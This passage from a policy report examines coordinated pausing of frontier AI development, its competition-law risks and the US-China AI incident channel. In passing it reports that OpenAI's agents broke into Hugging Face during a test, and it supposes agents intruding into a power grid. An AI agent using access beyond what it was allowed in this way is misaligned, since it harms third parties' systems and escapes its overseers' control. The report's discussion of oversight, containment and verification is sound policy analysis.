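2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
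4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a pause covers training, deployment, access to similar models already on the market, and publication of related research, but they do not list internal use separately. If "deployment" means release to customers, a company could stop selling a dangerous model while its own researchers went on using it. The scheme's fourth step would prevent most of this internal use, since they suggest isolating the model from other computers. They are less certain that developers should stop doing related research as well as publishing it, though stopping the research matters most when a model is used to build its successor.

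The paper describes four versions. In the first, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In the second, developers agree with one another to pause under set conditions. In the third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the fourth, the law requires them to run the tests and to pause.

Public pressure would do little about Kestrel, because the public does not know that it exists. An agreement among developers would add a duty to pause, but the company hiding Kestrel would also be responsible for testing and reporting it. A common auditor would be better placed, and Alaga and Schuett suggest that each audit contract give the auditor the right to notify the other developers. An embedded evaluator would need to send a similar notice about an undeclared model. Only a legal requirement could force a developer that had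 not signed anything to provide access.

To use the scheme for breaches, the parties would replace "fails a set of evaluations" with "refuses access or keeps an undeclared model". They should also change who pauses, so that only the party at fault has to stop its research. If one party's violation stopped everyone's research, a developer that had fallen behind could break the rules to hold back the leader. The parties should reserve a joint pause for cases where the hidden model turns out to be dangerous in a way other models might share.

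Alaga and Schuett do not specify the danger threshold or define a "similar" model. They report a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This shows support for the principle, but disagreement is more likely over where to set the threshold. The same survey found little support for letting laboratories scrutinise one another, which is another reason to use an outside auditor.

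### Competition law

Companies that agree to pause together may be breaking the law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, such as agreements among competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a legal analysis published in June, argues that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement of this kind.

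He finds that the risk differs between the four versions of coordinated pausing.

| Version | Risk under competition law, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree to pause | High; a court might condemn it automatically |
| Common auditor triggers the pause | Easier to defend, but one firm's failure still limits another firm's output |
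| Law requires the pause | The problem largely disappears |

Felstead points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The voluntary version with the least legal risk is therefore also the weakest. A safety justification might not protect a pause in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that courts might treat catastrophic AI risks more charitably, but a company would still risk years of litigation, with triple damages if it lost.

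If five developers jointly penalized a sixth for refusing inspectors, for instance by pressing cloud companies not to serve it, the sixth could complain of a group boycott. An overseer could lower this risk by publishing its finding and leaving each developer to respond alone, but the developers would then lose the certainty of a joint response that makes a penalty credible.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services brought a test case against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements,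 according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them calling cooperation a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

The claim that there was an agreement looks weak, because four executives who publicly endorse an essay have not obviously committed themselves to anything. A similar claim against a working system with declarations, inspectors and penalties would be stronger. The lawsuit may therefore discourage future agreements more than it punishes the alleged one.

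Amodei anticipated the problem in the essay, asking the government to mediate between companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before it began. Both can be right, because they had different activities in mind. OpenAI can admit evaluators on its own, but it would need legal protection to agree with Google on how fast either company may proceed.

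However, a waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover joint penalties. It would also have to bind more than the federal authorities. Felstead notes that federal enforcement decisions do not bind state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs can also sue. The White House Accord does not solve the problem, because informal approval from the executive branch does not by itself exempt companies from the Sherman Act. No waiver appears to have been granted by December 2026.

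Felstead would prefer a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy, but he considers this the least likely outcome in the near term. A more modest step would be new federal guidance on cooperation between competitors, on which the authorities had already opened an inquiry. He does not want a general exemption, because companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. For an access regime, Congress could protect a short list of actions, such as sharing declarations with an overseer and suspending a party after a finding by a neutral body, but exclude prices, products and release dates.

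### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Competition law does not stop states from making agreements with each other, but the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. At their summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

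Neither quoted statement gives either side a right to inspect, a duty to declare models or a deadline for answering questions, and neither defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments were still establishing the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release". That wording would not cover a model that a company never intends to release, and neither do several of the domestic rules.

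Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. Such a commitment would also be very hard to verify, since Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable kind of agreement they examined. The dialogue has started with one of the easier subjects, sharing knowledge of AI risks, which Harack and colleagues think states could do verifiably today, within political limits.

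The channel could be useful even without access. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick call could help persuade Beijing that the intrusion was not an attack by the US government. But China would have to take the explanation on trust, and Washington might not know much more than the company had told it. If the intruder was an undeclared model, the company would have reason to say as little as possible.

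In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could privately raise suspected violations of their arms agreements. The commission settled some ambiguities but could not compel either side to answer. The United States objected to a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The radar was visible to satellites throughout those six years. An undeclared AI model would not be, so a similar commission for AI would also need a procedure for requesting records.

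In late 2026 there was little sign that the United States and China wanted an arms control treaty for AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said such a treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared Amodei's plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware. The two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
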